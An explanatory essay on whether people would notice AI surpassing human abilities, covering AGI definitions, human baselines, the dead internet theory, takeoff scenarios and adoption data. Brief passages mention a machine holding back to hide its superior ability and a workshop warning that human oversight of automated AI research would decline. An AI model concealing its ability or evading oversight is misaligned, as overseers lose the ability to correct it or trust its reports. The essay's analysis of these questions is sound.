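# Whether humans would recognise the moment AI surpasses human abilities

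## What counts as surpassing humans, and what counts as noticing it

Artificial intelligence (AI) has been better than people at some tasks, such as chess, for decades. Many researchers expect it to surpass human ability much more broadly, but they disagree about when. There is also disagreement about whether people would recognise that moment if it came. Some think it could go unnoticed because machine activity online has come to look so much like human activity. Others expect tests and visible consequences to make it obvious. Still others deny that there is a single moment to recognise.

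These camps can easily misunderstand each other because the phrase "AI surpasses humans" specifies neither the tasks nor the humans. A *crossing* is the point at which AI passes the ability of a stated group of humans on a stated task or set of tasks. Nobody can date a crossing, or ask who noticed it, without first specifying both.

### Which tasks

The simplest case is an AI surpassing humans at one task. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is far better than people at the board game Go and useless at everything else. Surpassing humans at most or all tasks requires breadth as well as skill. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), treats the two as independent, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, the kind behind ChatGPT) were general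 but barely articulate.

Saying that AI has surpassed humans at "most" or "all" abilities is meaningful only with a list of those abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides human cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also lists ten abilities, but a different ten, with separate entries for mathematics and for reading and writing. It gives GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Researchers call such a profile "jagged". A machine with a jagged profile can outperform people on most of a list for years while still failing one item, which keeps it from surpassing them on all of it.

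Morris and colleagues' scale of AI ability sorts systems into narrow and general. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), prefer five degrees of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), these degrees depend on how wide a range of tasks a system has mastered.

Which abilities to include on the list is also a matter of choice. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical abilities, so a system that could not carry a chair upstairs could still score 100%. Even a complete list of human abilities would leave out some tasks that machines can do. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) gives the example of programs that predict a person's age from an image of the retina. Unaided humans can only guess at this, so outperforming them on it means very little.

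### Which humans

Whether an AI surpasses humans at translating from Finnish depends on which humans it is compared with. The median adult in the world cannot do it at all, so almost any working program surpasses that adult. The median professional translator is much harder to surpass, and the best living translator is harder still. A team of translators and editors with a year to spend might do better than any of these individuals.

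*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) rates AI systems by comparing them with people of different skill levels. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, an "emerging" system equals or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th, and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. "Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so the percentiles set a higher bar than they would for adults in general.

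GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, shows how much the comparison group matters. Early reports put it at the 90th percentile on the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. The newsletter One Useful Thing describes a re-analysis that put it at the 69th percentile overall and at the 48th among those who pass. So the same performance was better than the median candidate's but slightly worse than that of the median successful candidate, who is closer to what most people mean by a lawyer.

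A *human baseline* is the score that a specified group of people gets on the same tasks as the machine under specified conditions. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, using the same instructions, answer format and tools that the machine gets. A large sample of this kind gives a good estimate of the median score but a poor estimate of the best expert's score, because that expert is almost certainly not in the sample. Burnell and colleagues therefore want further scrutiny even of a system that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten faculties.

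The hardest standard for an AI to surpass is humanity working together, because an AI could beat every individual and still lose to the group. Yampolskiy thought in 2020 that a single agent with the combined abilities of existing programs would outperform any person on average across all possible problems, "but perhaps not humanity as a whole". Hendrycks and colleagues exclude this standard from their definition. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues use it for superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

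The date fixes the human baseline, which would otherwise keep rising as people get better tools. In the extreme case, people could win any contest by first building a superintelligence and then getting the answer from it. The same problem arises on a small scale with any office worker who uses an AI assistant, because someone has to decide whether the baseline includes the assistant.

Some researchers doubt that the human level deserves this much attention. Ben Goertzel, an early champion of general AI, told Musser that it is "an arbitrary point". Yann LeCun and his co-authors make the related complaint that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, as The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. They may well be right, but the question of recognition is still about the human level.

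### AGI, superintelligence and singularity

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. According to Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg came up with it independently in 2001. Definitions differ on which humans and which tasks to use for the comparison. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as performing at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, while Hendrycks and colleagues require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Since current systems are already superhuman in many respects, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks, which makes "human-level" a loose description. Musser quotes a Google vice president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, as saying that many people now use AGI to mean something far above human ability. Musser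 adds that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions. Anyone who reads in 2026 that AGI has arrived therefore needs to check which definition the writer is using.

*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains. This definition is close to the wording of philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, which Business Today quotes in *What is 'super intelligence'?*. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, defines it more briefly as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", a definition that Outlook India repeats in *Beyond Human Intelligence*. Donald Trump proposed "super intelligence" as an official term in September 2026, but his administration had not defined it by the end of that month.

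The statistician I. J. Good had described much the same thing decades earlier, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". By this definition, the machine must outperform even the best individual by a wide margin at every intellectual task. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

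*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes Good's argument and uses the now usual name, *singularity*, for a supposed point after which AI-driven change outruns human prediction or control. In the stricter mathematical sense, a quantity reaches a singularity when it becomes infinite at a finite date. This happens if it grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size, because each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. Exponential growth, at a rate proportional to the quantity's size, stays finite at every date. Genewein and colleagues note that people use "singularity" for any very rapid take-off, even one that never reaches a mathematical singularity. In either sense, the term concerns what follows once AI surpasses human abilities, and AI could surpass them without a singularity.

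### An invented example

In an invented case, a job consists of three tasks, A, B and C, and an observer at the end of 2030 reviews AI's record on each.

| Task (invented) | AI passes the median worker | AI passes the best expert |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 2025 |
| B | 2025 | 2028 |
| C | 2027 | not yet |

The observer is certain of every entry, but she still has six answers to when AI surpassed humans at the job. Against the median worker, it did so in 2023 if one task is enough, in 2025 if most tasks are required, and in 2027 if all three are. Against the best expert, the same rules give 2025, 2028 and "not yet". These dates depend on the definition of surpassing, even though nobody disagrees about what the machines could do in any year. Two people who both answer 2025 may also have different events in mind. One may mean that AI surpassed the median worker at most tasks, and the other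 that it surpassed the best expert at a single task.

Counting the tasks equally was a choice too. If C takes up 60% of the working hours and "most" means most of the hours, the crossing moves from 2025 to 2027 against the median worker, and from 2028 to "not yet" against the best expert. An average score over the three tasks could give different dates, because a large enough lead on A could make up for a shortfall on C, but the table does not contain the scores needed to calculate them. A column for humanity working together would show dates no earlier than the best expert's, since the best expert is part of humanity.

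### What noticing involves

A crossing can happen without anyone noticing it. For people to notice it, four things have to happen. The performance has to leave a trace that someone could examine, such as a game score, a proof or a log of trades. Someone has to attribute the performance to a machine, where *attribution* means establishing whether a person or a machine did something, and which one. Someone has to compare the performance with a human baseline, and other people have to accept the result.

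Any of these can fail while the others hold. Suppose the invented task B, in which AI passes the best expert in 2028, consists of engineering puzzles. If the system never leaves the laboratory, outsiders have no trace of it, though it would still count on the scale of Morris and colleagues, which rates what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work. If its owner posts the solutions under a pseudonym, readers have the trace but may credit a gifted stranger. Even if the owner then admits that AI solved the puzzles, it may turn out that no leading engineer has tried them. If ten leading engineers do try them and lose, critics may object that they had too little time. Exame raised this last difficulty in *O abandono da 'inteligência artificial geral' e a busca por novos conceitos* (2025), asking which benchmark or which specialists would certify that superintelligence had arrived.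 Outlook India notes that there is no universally agreed technical threshold.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Attribution is not a problem here, because the testers know that a machine is answering. Comparison is also possible if people have done the same tasks. Acceptance can still be a problem, because people often disagree about what the score represents. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts the AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 argument that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data without producing any general capacity to reason.

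In a *Turing test*, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a human judge holds a written conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. In the three-party version, the judge chats with one of each at the same time and must say which is the person. The machine does well when judges cannot tell, so the test concerns attribution and does not measure whether the machine is better than people at anything. Yampolskiy points out that it covers only human-level intelligence in human domains. A machine that instantly multiplied ten-digit numbers during the chat would reveal that it was not a person.

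It also matters who notices. A developer has the logs and can easily tell which system produced the work, but may lack a good human baseline or not want to publish one. Specialists, such as mathematicians or professional chess players, know the human range first-hand but can judge only the work that reaches them. Most of the public never examines the evidence. They hear that AI has surpassed humans at something once others have accepted it, or they infer it from changes in their own jobs. Acceptance can also be partial, since close colleagues may believe a result that the rest of the profession doubts for another year.

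Timing varies in the same way. People notice at once if they complete the steps within days or weeks of the crossing. They notice after a delay if the steps take months or years, perhaps because nobody has tested a suitable group of humans. They notice only in hindsight if nobody puts the evidence together while the machine is still near the human level, and someone later works out the date from old records, as the observer in 2030 does. For the same crossing, the developer may notice that week, specialists may be convinced the following year, and the public may learn of it only in hindsight, from a historian.

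## The case that it would pass unnoticed, and the case that it would be obvious

A developer with its own test results is well placed to notice a crossing. The argument that people would miss one therefore starts elsewhere, on the open internet, where they come across the work of strangers and rarely ask who made it. In its strongest form, the argument runs:

1. Online, people see outputs such as posts, pictures and code, and do not see who or what produced them.
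2. Machine outputs now resemble human ones so closely that people cannot reliably tell them apart.
3. People recognise that a machine is better than humans only if they attribute a performance to the machine and compare it with human performance.
4. So machines could outperform humans online while people took the results for ordinary human activity.

The conclusion follows as long as nobody who knows what the machines are doing tells everyone else. It is also modest, since the claim is only that the moment could pass unnoticed.

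Premise 1 is hard to dispute. In *There are now more bots than humans on the web*, Andrew Griffin updates the old joke that on the internet nobody knows you're a dog, adding that nobody knows you're a bot either. People could not see who was posting even before language models existed. According to a 2023 essay in The New Atlantis, Reddit's founders filled the site in its early days with posts from made-up accounts, partly to make it look busy, and this worked because people liked the posts.

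Premise 2 is less secure. Machines do not have to be very good to satisfy it, because, as The New Atlantis points out, a bot can routinely fool people without human-level intellect. But this also means that a bot can pass for human without surpassing humans, and may even write worse than the people it imitates.

A machine far better than any person at something would also produce work that differs from human work in exactly that respect, so the work might not pass as human. Defenders of the argument can reply that gifted strangers exist, and that readers seldom see enough of one author's work to become suspicious. The operator could also spread the work over many accounts or have the machine hold back. But a machine that holds back hides its superior ability by producing ordinary work, and readers who see nothing remarkable in that work have judged it correctly.

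### The dead internet theory

The idea that machines have quietly replaced people online is best known as the *dead internet theory*. Rogelberg (2025), in *Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian says ‘so much of the internet is dead’*, traces it to a 2021 post by the user IlluminatiPirate on the Agora Road forum. Futurism's *Bots on Bots* dates the thread to January of that year. Related speculation had circulated on forums since the late 2010s, according to the survey *The Dead Internet Theory* (2025). Many more people heard of it through The Atlantic's article *The ‘Dead-Internet Theory’ Is Wrong but Feels True*.

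*Dead Internet Theory* (Felton, 2024) quotes an influential post on the theory, whose writer complains that the internet "feels empty and devoid of people" and that, compared with 2007, there is nothing left to do or read on it. The writer blames a large, deliberate effort to manipulate culture, carried out by bots and by paid employees who produce content and respond to it. So even according to the theory, people produce some of the fake content. Believers usually date the internet's death to 2016 or 2017. The New Atlantis lists the supposed culprits as the American government, which wants to control opinion, and corporations, which want to sell things.

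The theory combines three claims that should be judged separately. The first, that a great deal of online activity is automated, is true. The security firms that Rogelberg cites attribute between a third and a half of internet traffic to bots. The second is that hardly any people are left online. Felton rejects this, pointing out that traffic is not the same as content. When an attacker overloads a website with automated requests, for example, the requests add to traffic without adding any content. He says that people still produced most content in early 2024. The third claim, that someone coordinates all this to control the population, is the actual conspiracy theory. Spammers, advertisers and swindlers each have their own reasons to run bots, so a large number of bots is no evidence of a single plan.

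The evidence believers cited in 2021 was fairly crude. The Atlantic describes Twitter accounts that kept posting slight variations on one joke about hating texting and wanting a kiss. One of these posts received more than 48,000 likes. People grew suspicious because the posts were nearly identical, but a more capable program could have varied them enough to remove that clue.

By 2025, people in the technology industry had started to take the theory more seriously. In September, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that a lot of Twitter accounts seemed to be run by language models. The next month, Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian said that much of the internet was now dead. Rogelberg reports both remarks, which were impressions rather than measurements.

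Even if the whole theory were true, it would not describe AI surpassing human abilities. It concerns machines replacing people, and the bots of 2016 were not better than people at conversation or jokes. Prospect treats the theory as a thought experiment about how long it would take you to notice that you were the last human on the internet. That tests only whether you can tell bots from people. Someone could fail to notice for years because the bots were good mimics, or because he was not paying much attention.

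The theory does show that public suspicion can arrive early. IlluminatiPirate announced the takeover nearly two years before the release of ChatGPT. People who heard the claim in 2021 and found it false may be slower to believe a similar one later, when there is more evidence for it. And if some people are always saying that machines have taken over, their saying so in a particular year is little evidence that it happened then.

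The blog Astral Codex Ten argues that hidden bots will stay rare because people already screen out strangers who want to befriend or persuade them, mostly by talking to those they know or who come recommended. Websites could demand payment or proof of identity if the problem became bad enough. Companies would also fear the backlash if a customer discovered that a friend they had known for a year was a bot selling soft drinks. The blog's author gave a 95% chance that in 2030 fewer than 10% of his readers would report having had a good friend for over a month who they learned or strongly suspected was a chatbot.

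I doubt this forecast can settle much, because it relies on what readers report, and a reader who never suspected a friend was a chatbot would answer no.

A low figure in 2030 could mean either that there were few such bots or that there were many that went undetected.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for programs that are openly AI agents, appeared in early 2026. Agents can take many actions without a person directing each one. Those on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, software that gives an agent access to everything on its user's computer. In his February 2026 essay *Into the mist*, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic calls Moltbook the first large gathering of agents in the messy conditions of the real world. It had tens of thousands of agents, compared with tens or perhaps hundreds in earlier demonstrations.

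He found posts about security holes in OpenClaw and how it feels to switch from one underlying model to another, along with many cryptocurrency scams. He writes that reading the site is like reading Reddit if 90% of the posters were aliens pretending to be human. He expects large parts of the internet to become like this, with people coming across conversations among a hundred thousand agents that refer to ideas people do not share and trade in currencies designed for machines. He thinks people will need translation agents to follow any of it, and a way to make sure these agents keep working for them.

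Unlike in the argument about hidden authors, readers of Moltbook know that they are looking at machine activity, although they cannot tell from the label how far a human operator told an agent what to post. If Clark is right about the future, readers would notice that something was going on but would be unable to follow the conversations well enough to tell whether they were cleverer than human ones or elaborate nonsense. Nothing that Clark describes from the site itself was beyond human ability, so Moltbook illustrates how a crossing might become hard to judge but is not evidence that one had taken place.

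### Many systems, and work above the human level

Moltbook also suggests two variants of the argument, neither of which needs the machines to pass as people. One concerns ability that is spread over many systems:

1. People usually test or watch one system at a time.
2. A collection of systems can have an ability that none of its members has.
3. So the collection could surpass humans while every member that people examined looked ordinary.

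Suppose 200 accounts on an advice forum each belong to a program that knows one narrow subject, such as the tax law of a single country. Each account looks like a well-informed hobbyist. No person could answer well on all 200 subjects, but no reader follows all 200 accounts, so nobody sees the programs' combined range.

Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularised the idea of the singularity, took seriously the possibility that humanity and its networks, computers and databases could together become effective enough to count as a superhuman being. He describes this scenario in a 2008 essay excerpted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*. Vinge (2010) adds that hundreds of thousands of researchers are working on the various paths to a singularity, many of them without knowing it.

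The 200 programs in this variant outperform any one person, but so could 200 human specialists, who are a fairer comparison. To surpass humanity working together, the collection would have to produce results that no group of people could, not just cover many subjects at an ordinary level. Such results are harder to overlook.

The other variant concerns the judges:

1. To see that one piece of work is better than another, a judge has to understand what makes it better.
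2. Above some level, no human understands this.
3. So people could not recognise improvements above that level.

Vinge compares the singularity to the rise of humans among the animals, which the animals could not understand. But a chimpanzee that cannot tell a good proof from a bad one can still see that its forest is gone, and people may likewise be able to see the results of work they cannot follow.

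Premise 1 is also false for many tasks. Spectators can see who won a chess game even if they could never have found the winning moves, and anyone with a stopwatch can see which of two programs runs faster. The variant is more convincing for work with no external result to check, such as political advice or literary criticism, where a reader who misses the point may well mark the work down.

Anthropic encountered a similar problem when hiring engineers. Clark recounts that over 1,000 applicants had taken a test in which they made code run more efficiently on a simulated chip. Its model Claude Opus 4 did better than most of them under the same time limit, but Anthropic could still use the test to identify the strongest applicants. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, matched even those, and Anthropic could no longer distinguish its best applicants' work from the model's. People could still outperform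 the model if they had unlimited time.

The test could no longer show who was better from roughly the point where the model caught up with the best applicants. Anthropic noticed this straight away. It had a trace, knew which system had done the work, and had an unusually good human baseline. The case supports the worry that a test can stop being informative, but it also shows people recognising that a model had caught up with humans on a particular task, under a particular time limit, soon after it happened.

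### The argument that it would be obvious

Those who expect people to notice rely on consequences and tests, and much less on anyone's ability to spot a bot. Their argument, put as strongly as possible, is:

1. AI that surpassed humans broadly would also surpass them at designing AI, which would make progress run away faster than in any earlier technical revolution.
2. A change that large would show in jobs and in the spread of ideas, and people could observe it without knowing who wrote any particular post.
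3. The developer would have strong commercial reasons to announce what it had built.
4. Other people could check the announcement by looking for tasks that humans find easy and the system cannot do.
5. So people would know soon after it happened.

Premises 1 and 2 describe one way of finding out that AI has surpassed human abilities, and premises 3 and 4 describe another. Both would have to fail for everyone to miss it.

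The runaway scenario comes from Vinge's 1993 essay, which builds on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Vinge reasons that animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster would leave humans behind in the same way, and developments expected to take a million years might happen within a century.

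He also lists symptoms that people should see as the singularity approaches. Automation would replace increasingly high-level jobs, until the old predictions of mass technological unemployment came true. Truly productive work would fall to an ever smaller elite. Ideas would spread faster, and even the most radical would quickly become commonplace. Science-fiction writers already felt unable to see past a certain point in the future, and he expected people in other creative fields to have the same difficulty.

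The automation of skilled jobs and the faster spread of ideas are both visible, but each could have another cause. Narrow programs can automate skilled jobs one at a time without any of those programs being generally intelligent, and ideas spread faster once everyone has a phone. An observer who saw both trends could reasonably conclude that technology was advancing quickly, but could not use them to work out the year AI passed human ability. Both trends would also begin while AI was still approaching human ability, and might continue long after AI had surpassed it.

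Vinge did not think the event would come with a warning. It would probably surprise even the researchers involved, who might have been "just tweaking some parameters" of models that had shown no sign of life. This need not conflict with his list of symptoms, because people can fail to predict an event and still recognise it once it has happened.

How far this helps depends on how fast the change happens. Vinge's 2005 talk for Accelerating Change distinguishes a *hard takeoff*, which might take less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors, from a *soft takeoff*, which takes years. In the 2008 essay he leaned towards a hard takeoff, in which one successful experiment transforms the world in hours. People could hardly overlook that. But he says that even the exact beginning and end of a soft takeoff might be debated. The claim that the change would be obvious is therefore much stronger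 for a hard takeoff. AI could also surpass humans at most tasks without any takeoff.

Rapid progress could also make the change harder to recognise while it was happening. According to Clark's summary of a July 2025 workshop on the automation of AI research, participants warned that faster progress would make it harder for researchers, executives, policymakers and the public to notice what AI systems were becoming able to do. Human oversight of the research would probably decline at the same time. Even if a few people understood what was happening several days before everyone else, the change would not have gone unnoticed.

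A contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* goes further, imagining a fraction of humanity passing beyond everyone else's view while the bulk "will barely be aware anyway". The writer adds that this fraction could command physical power only by dealing with the rest of us. That seems right, and it limits how much could go unnoticed. A superhuman system might escape notice if it only thinks, but it would have to get any factories, electricity or land it needed from somebody.

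### The motive to announce

Being able to say that its latest system outperforms human experts helps an AI developer attract customers and investors. Anthropic published the story of its recruitment test even though it had to admit that its own models kept breaking the test. This incentive to publicise results is a serious problem for the argument about hidden authors. People can recognise a crossing from one well-documented performance by a system they know to be a machine, even if the same system also writes posts under many false names.

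Some owners of superhuman systems have reasons to keep quiet about them. A trading firm with a superhuman forecaster would lose money by explaining it to competitors. The workshop that Clark describes concluded that automated AI research could give whoever had it a rapidly growing advantage and cause major strategic surprise, so a government or a company might prefer to say nothing for a while. But staff can leak the secret, and more people have to keep it as time passes.

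The commercial motive also weakens the announcement as evidence, because a developer profits from claiming AGI whether or not it has AGI. As a hypothetical example, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has AGI and a 90% chance that it is merely close. If she expects the developer to announce AGI with 95% probability in the first case and 50% in the second, an announcement should raise her estimate that it has AGI from 10% to only about 17%.

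If the announcement comes, her belief should rise only to about 17% (0.095 / 0.545). If it doesn't, her belief should fall to about 1% (0.005 / 0.455). On these numbers, she learns more from silence than from an announcement. Because commercial developers have a motive to announce AGI, it is unlikely that one has it and has said nothing, but she still needs another way to find out whether an announcement is true.

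### Chollet's criterion

François Chollet, who argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill and not general ability, has proposed a criterion that could serve as this check. He says AGI is here when people can no longer come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. By this criterion, AGI has arrived if many people search hard for such a task and none of them finds one.

IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes disputes over which tasks count and which humans set the standard. Chollet's criterion avoids some of these disputes because it allows any task that ordinary people find easy, so it doesn't require a list of tasks or a search for the world's best expert. People could still disagree about whether physical tasks such as folding laundry are allowed, and about how many people have to find a task easy.

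This standard is demanding and would tend to give a late date for AGI, since AGI has not arrived if a system with uneven abilities fails even one puzzle that a ten-year-old can do.

The criterion also produces a result only after a delay, because one failed attempt to find a task proves very little. Testers have to keep looking until they are confident that no such task exists, and even then they may have run out of imagination. They can test only systems they have access to, so they would miss one that its owner kept secret.

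### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides are partly talking about different events. The argument about hidden authors works best for systems somewhat better than people at things people do online, while the argument from consequences is strongest for superintelligence, or for an AGI that quickly leads to it. Where both sides mean the same event, their disagreement depends on four factual questions.

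- Can people, or detection software, tell machine activity from human activity? If they can do so reliably, premise 2 of the argument about hidden authors is false. If they cannot, that argument still needs the machines to be better than people as well as indistinguishable from them.
- Does superior performance show when nobody knows who is behind it? An anonymous player who never loses may attract attention for that very reason. If such players usually go unremarked, superiority offers much less protection against being overlooked than the critics of premise 2 suppose.
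- Do tests keep up with the machines? Both Chollet's criterion and any check on a developer's announcement depend on people being able to go on devising informative tasks and finding suitable humans to compare.
- What does a field look like after machines have taken it over? If the people who worked in it knew at the time what was happening, that favours those who expect a broader crossing to be obvious. If they carried on for years with the wrong idea of who was doing the work, the case for its passing unnoticed is a good deal stronger.

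## The view that there is no single moment to recognise

Several writers deny that there is a single moment to recognise, though people who argue over whether it would be missed or obvious assume there is. Some say that AI changes the world too slowly for any date to stand out. Others say that machine and human abilities are too different to compare, that people keep revising what counts as intelligence, or that steady growth looks the same from every point along it. These reasons are independent and do not all lead to the same conclusion.

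### AGI and the atomic bomb

In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that no level of AI ability has special significance and that any economic transformation would take decades. They think people picture AGI as something like the atomic bomb. The bomb made sense as a goal for the Manhattan Project because an explosion leaves no doubt that a bomb works, and because its use helped end the Second World War and soon changed world politics. Kapoor and Narayanan say AGI would have no equivalent of the explosion and no such rapid effects.

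The delay occurs because, after the invention, companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to write rules. Electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread. Meanwhile, workers would move to tasks that nobody had automated yet, so even an AI that could do most of today's paid work might not cause sudden mass unemployment.

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that anyone could identify AGI before these effects arrived. Whether a system meets OpenAI's 2018 definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", depends on the world as much as on the system. For example, medical researchers run experiments on patients, and AI cannot do their job if society does not let it do that, however capable it is. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to apply because those workings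 are hard to observe. Definitions based on test scores encourage developers to improve the scores without making the system useful. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that people could identify a system as AGI only in retrospect.

The reception of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, supports part of this view. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw marginal improvements. Kapoor and Narayanan guess that people had different fields in mind, and that the distance from general ability to a useful product varies greatly between fields.

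There could still have been a single moment even if its effects were slow. A person catches measles on a particular day, although the rash takes about two weeks to appear. The argument also needs the claim that only wide adoption can reveal what a system can do. Kapoor and Narayanan make this claim, arguing that no simulation captures the messiness of real work. That seems too strong. A year-long trial in a few hundred randomly chosen workplaces willing to hand whole jobs to AI would give a decent estimate long before the rest of the economy adopted it. Hospitals could not legally run that trial on their medical researchers, whose work involves experiments on patients, but most jobs do not involve such experiments.

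An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, raises another difficulty. Narayanan has described a fairly near future in which company heads could leave most of their big decisions to AI. Systems that could make those decisions would seem to be AGI, or close to it. If so, Narayanan expects something like AGI to arrive and denies only that its arrival would stand out.

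Kapoor and Narayanan add that a company's declaration of AGI would have no practical implications for businesses or governments. But at least one contract has given such a declaration practical effect. Under the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, Microsoft kept the right to be first to use OpenAI's technology in products until OpenAI declared AGI, and an expert panel would verify the declaration, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. A threshold with no natural significance can still matter if people attach consequences to it, as they do to an eighteenth birthday.

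### Adoption as a delayed signal

Current figures show AI spreading gradually, though perhaps faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends about 200,000 businesses a survey that asks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes was 17.3% in mid-November 2025, 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to the copy of the data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that pace, half of American businesses would be using AI towards the end of 2029.

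The wording of the question matters a good deal. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 12% of the largest firms said yes that September. It then asked about any business function, and by February around 30% did. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, points out that the two series are not comparable, so anyone who overlooked the change would think AI use among large firms had more than doubled in five months. In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question because of an executive order. The share was 25.0% in the survey ending 1 November, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

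Adoption has also kept close to what businesses expected. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the Census survey, 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year and 22% expected to be using it within six months, which is almost exactly what happened. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports a similar match for the first half of 2025. A sudden jump in what AI could do for businesses might make adoption differ greatly from these expectations, but that has not happened so far.

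A firm that uses AI once a fortnight to draft an advertisement counts the same in these figures as one that has automated its accounts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. Adoption also varies widely between industries. In May 2026 the rate was 39.7% in the information sector, about twice the national rate, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

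Many firms that use AI have yet to see much effect from it. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report on the consultancy McKinsey's survey of organisations around the world. The share of organisations expanding their use of AI agents had risen from 27% to 40% in a year among those with annual revenue above $1 billion, while it stayed at 22% among smaller ones. But organisations were still trying to capture more of the benefits their workers got from using AI individually. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years.

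More recent figures for small businesses show a similar gap. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its programme for small-business owners. Of these, 86% said they used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, as The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports. Owners who have taken a business course are probably keener on AI than most, so the gap is more informative than the 86%.

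AI may still be too unreliable for most work, or it may already be able to do much of the work in firms that have not reorganised around it. Either situation could produce all these numbers, so adoption figures cannot show when AI passes human ability. They also cannot show how fast a much better system would spread. One that could take over a whole job without any reorganisation would avoid many of the delays that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. But if they are right about the delays, someone who waits for profits to rise before believing that AI has passed human ability could be years late.

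### Altman's precedent

In a 2024 interview with the podcast 20VC, Sam Altman predicted that in five years people would be saying "the AGI moment came and went", and that society would have changed surprisingly little. He compared this to the Turing test. He said that if people had been asked five years earlier whether computers would pass it, they would have answered no, but that computers then passed it and not much changed. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'* paraphrases him as saying that the feat went "whooshing by".

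In December 2025, Sam Altman proposed on the Big Technology Podcast that everyone agree that "AGI kinda went whooshing by", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. He said AGI had not changed the world much, although it would in the long term, and described a "fuzzy period" in which some people think it exists.

The muted response to AI passing the Turing test is a weak precedent for AGI. Scientific American notes that when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed the test in 2025, the achievement barely made the news. But many researchers already doubted that the test measured intelligence, and passing it has no direct economic effect, since few people apart from fraudsters need a machine that can pass for a person. A system able to do most paid work would have customers straight away. The precedent shows that a famous threshold can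 pass quietly when little depends on it. AGI would pass as quietly only if adoption were slow, and the Turing test provides no evidence about how fast adoption would be.

Altman also regretted on the podcast that "we never defined" AGI, although OpenAI has had a definition since 2018. He then defined superintelligence as a system that does a better job than any person, even one assisted by AI, as American president or as head of a major company or very large laboratory. If people missed AGI partly because they hadn't agreed on what would count, agreeing on a definition of superintelligence beforehand should make it harder to miss.

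### Uneven abilities

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, object to the word "surpass". They argue that human intelligence belongs to a living body, which has needs and learns continuously by acting in the world. A language model has no body or needs, but developers have trained it on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. It drafts contracts better than nearly everyone, yet fails at things any child can do. They conclude that there is "no single ladder" for humans and machines to climb, so asking which is more intelligent makes no sense.

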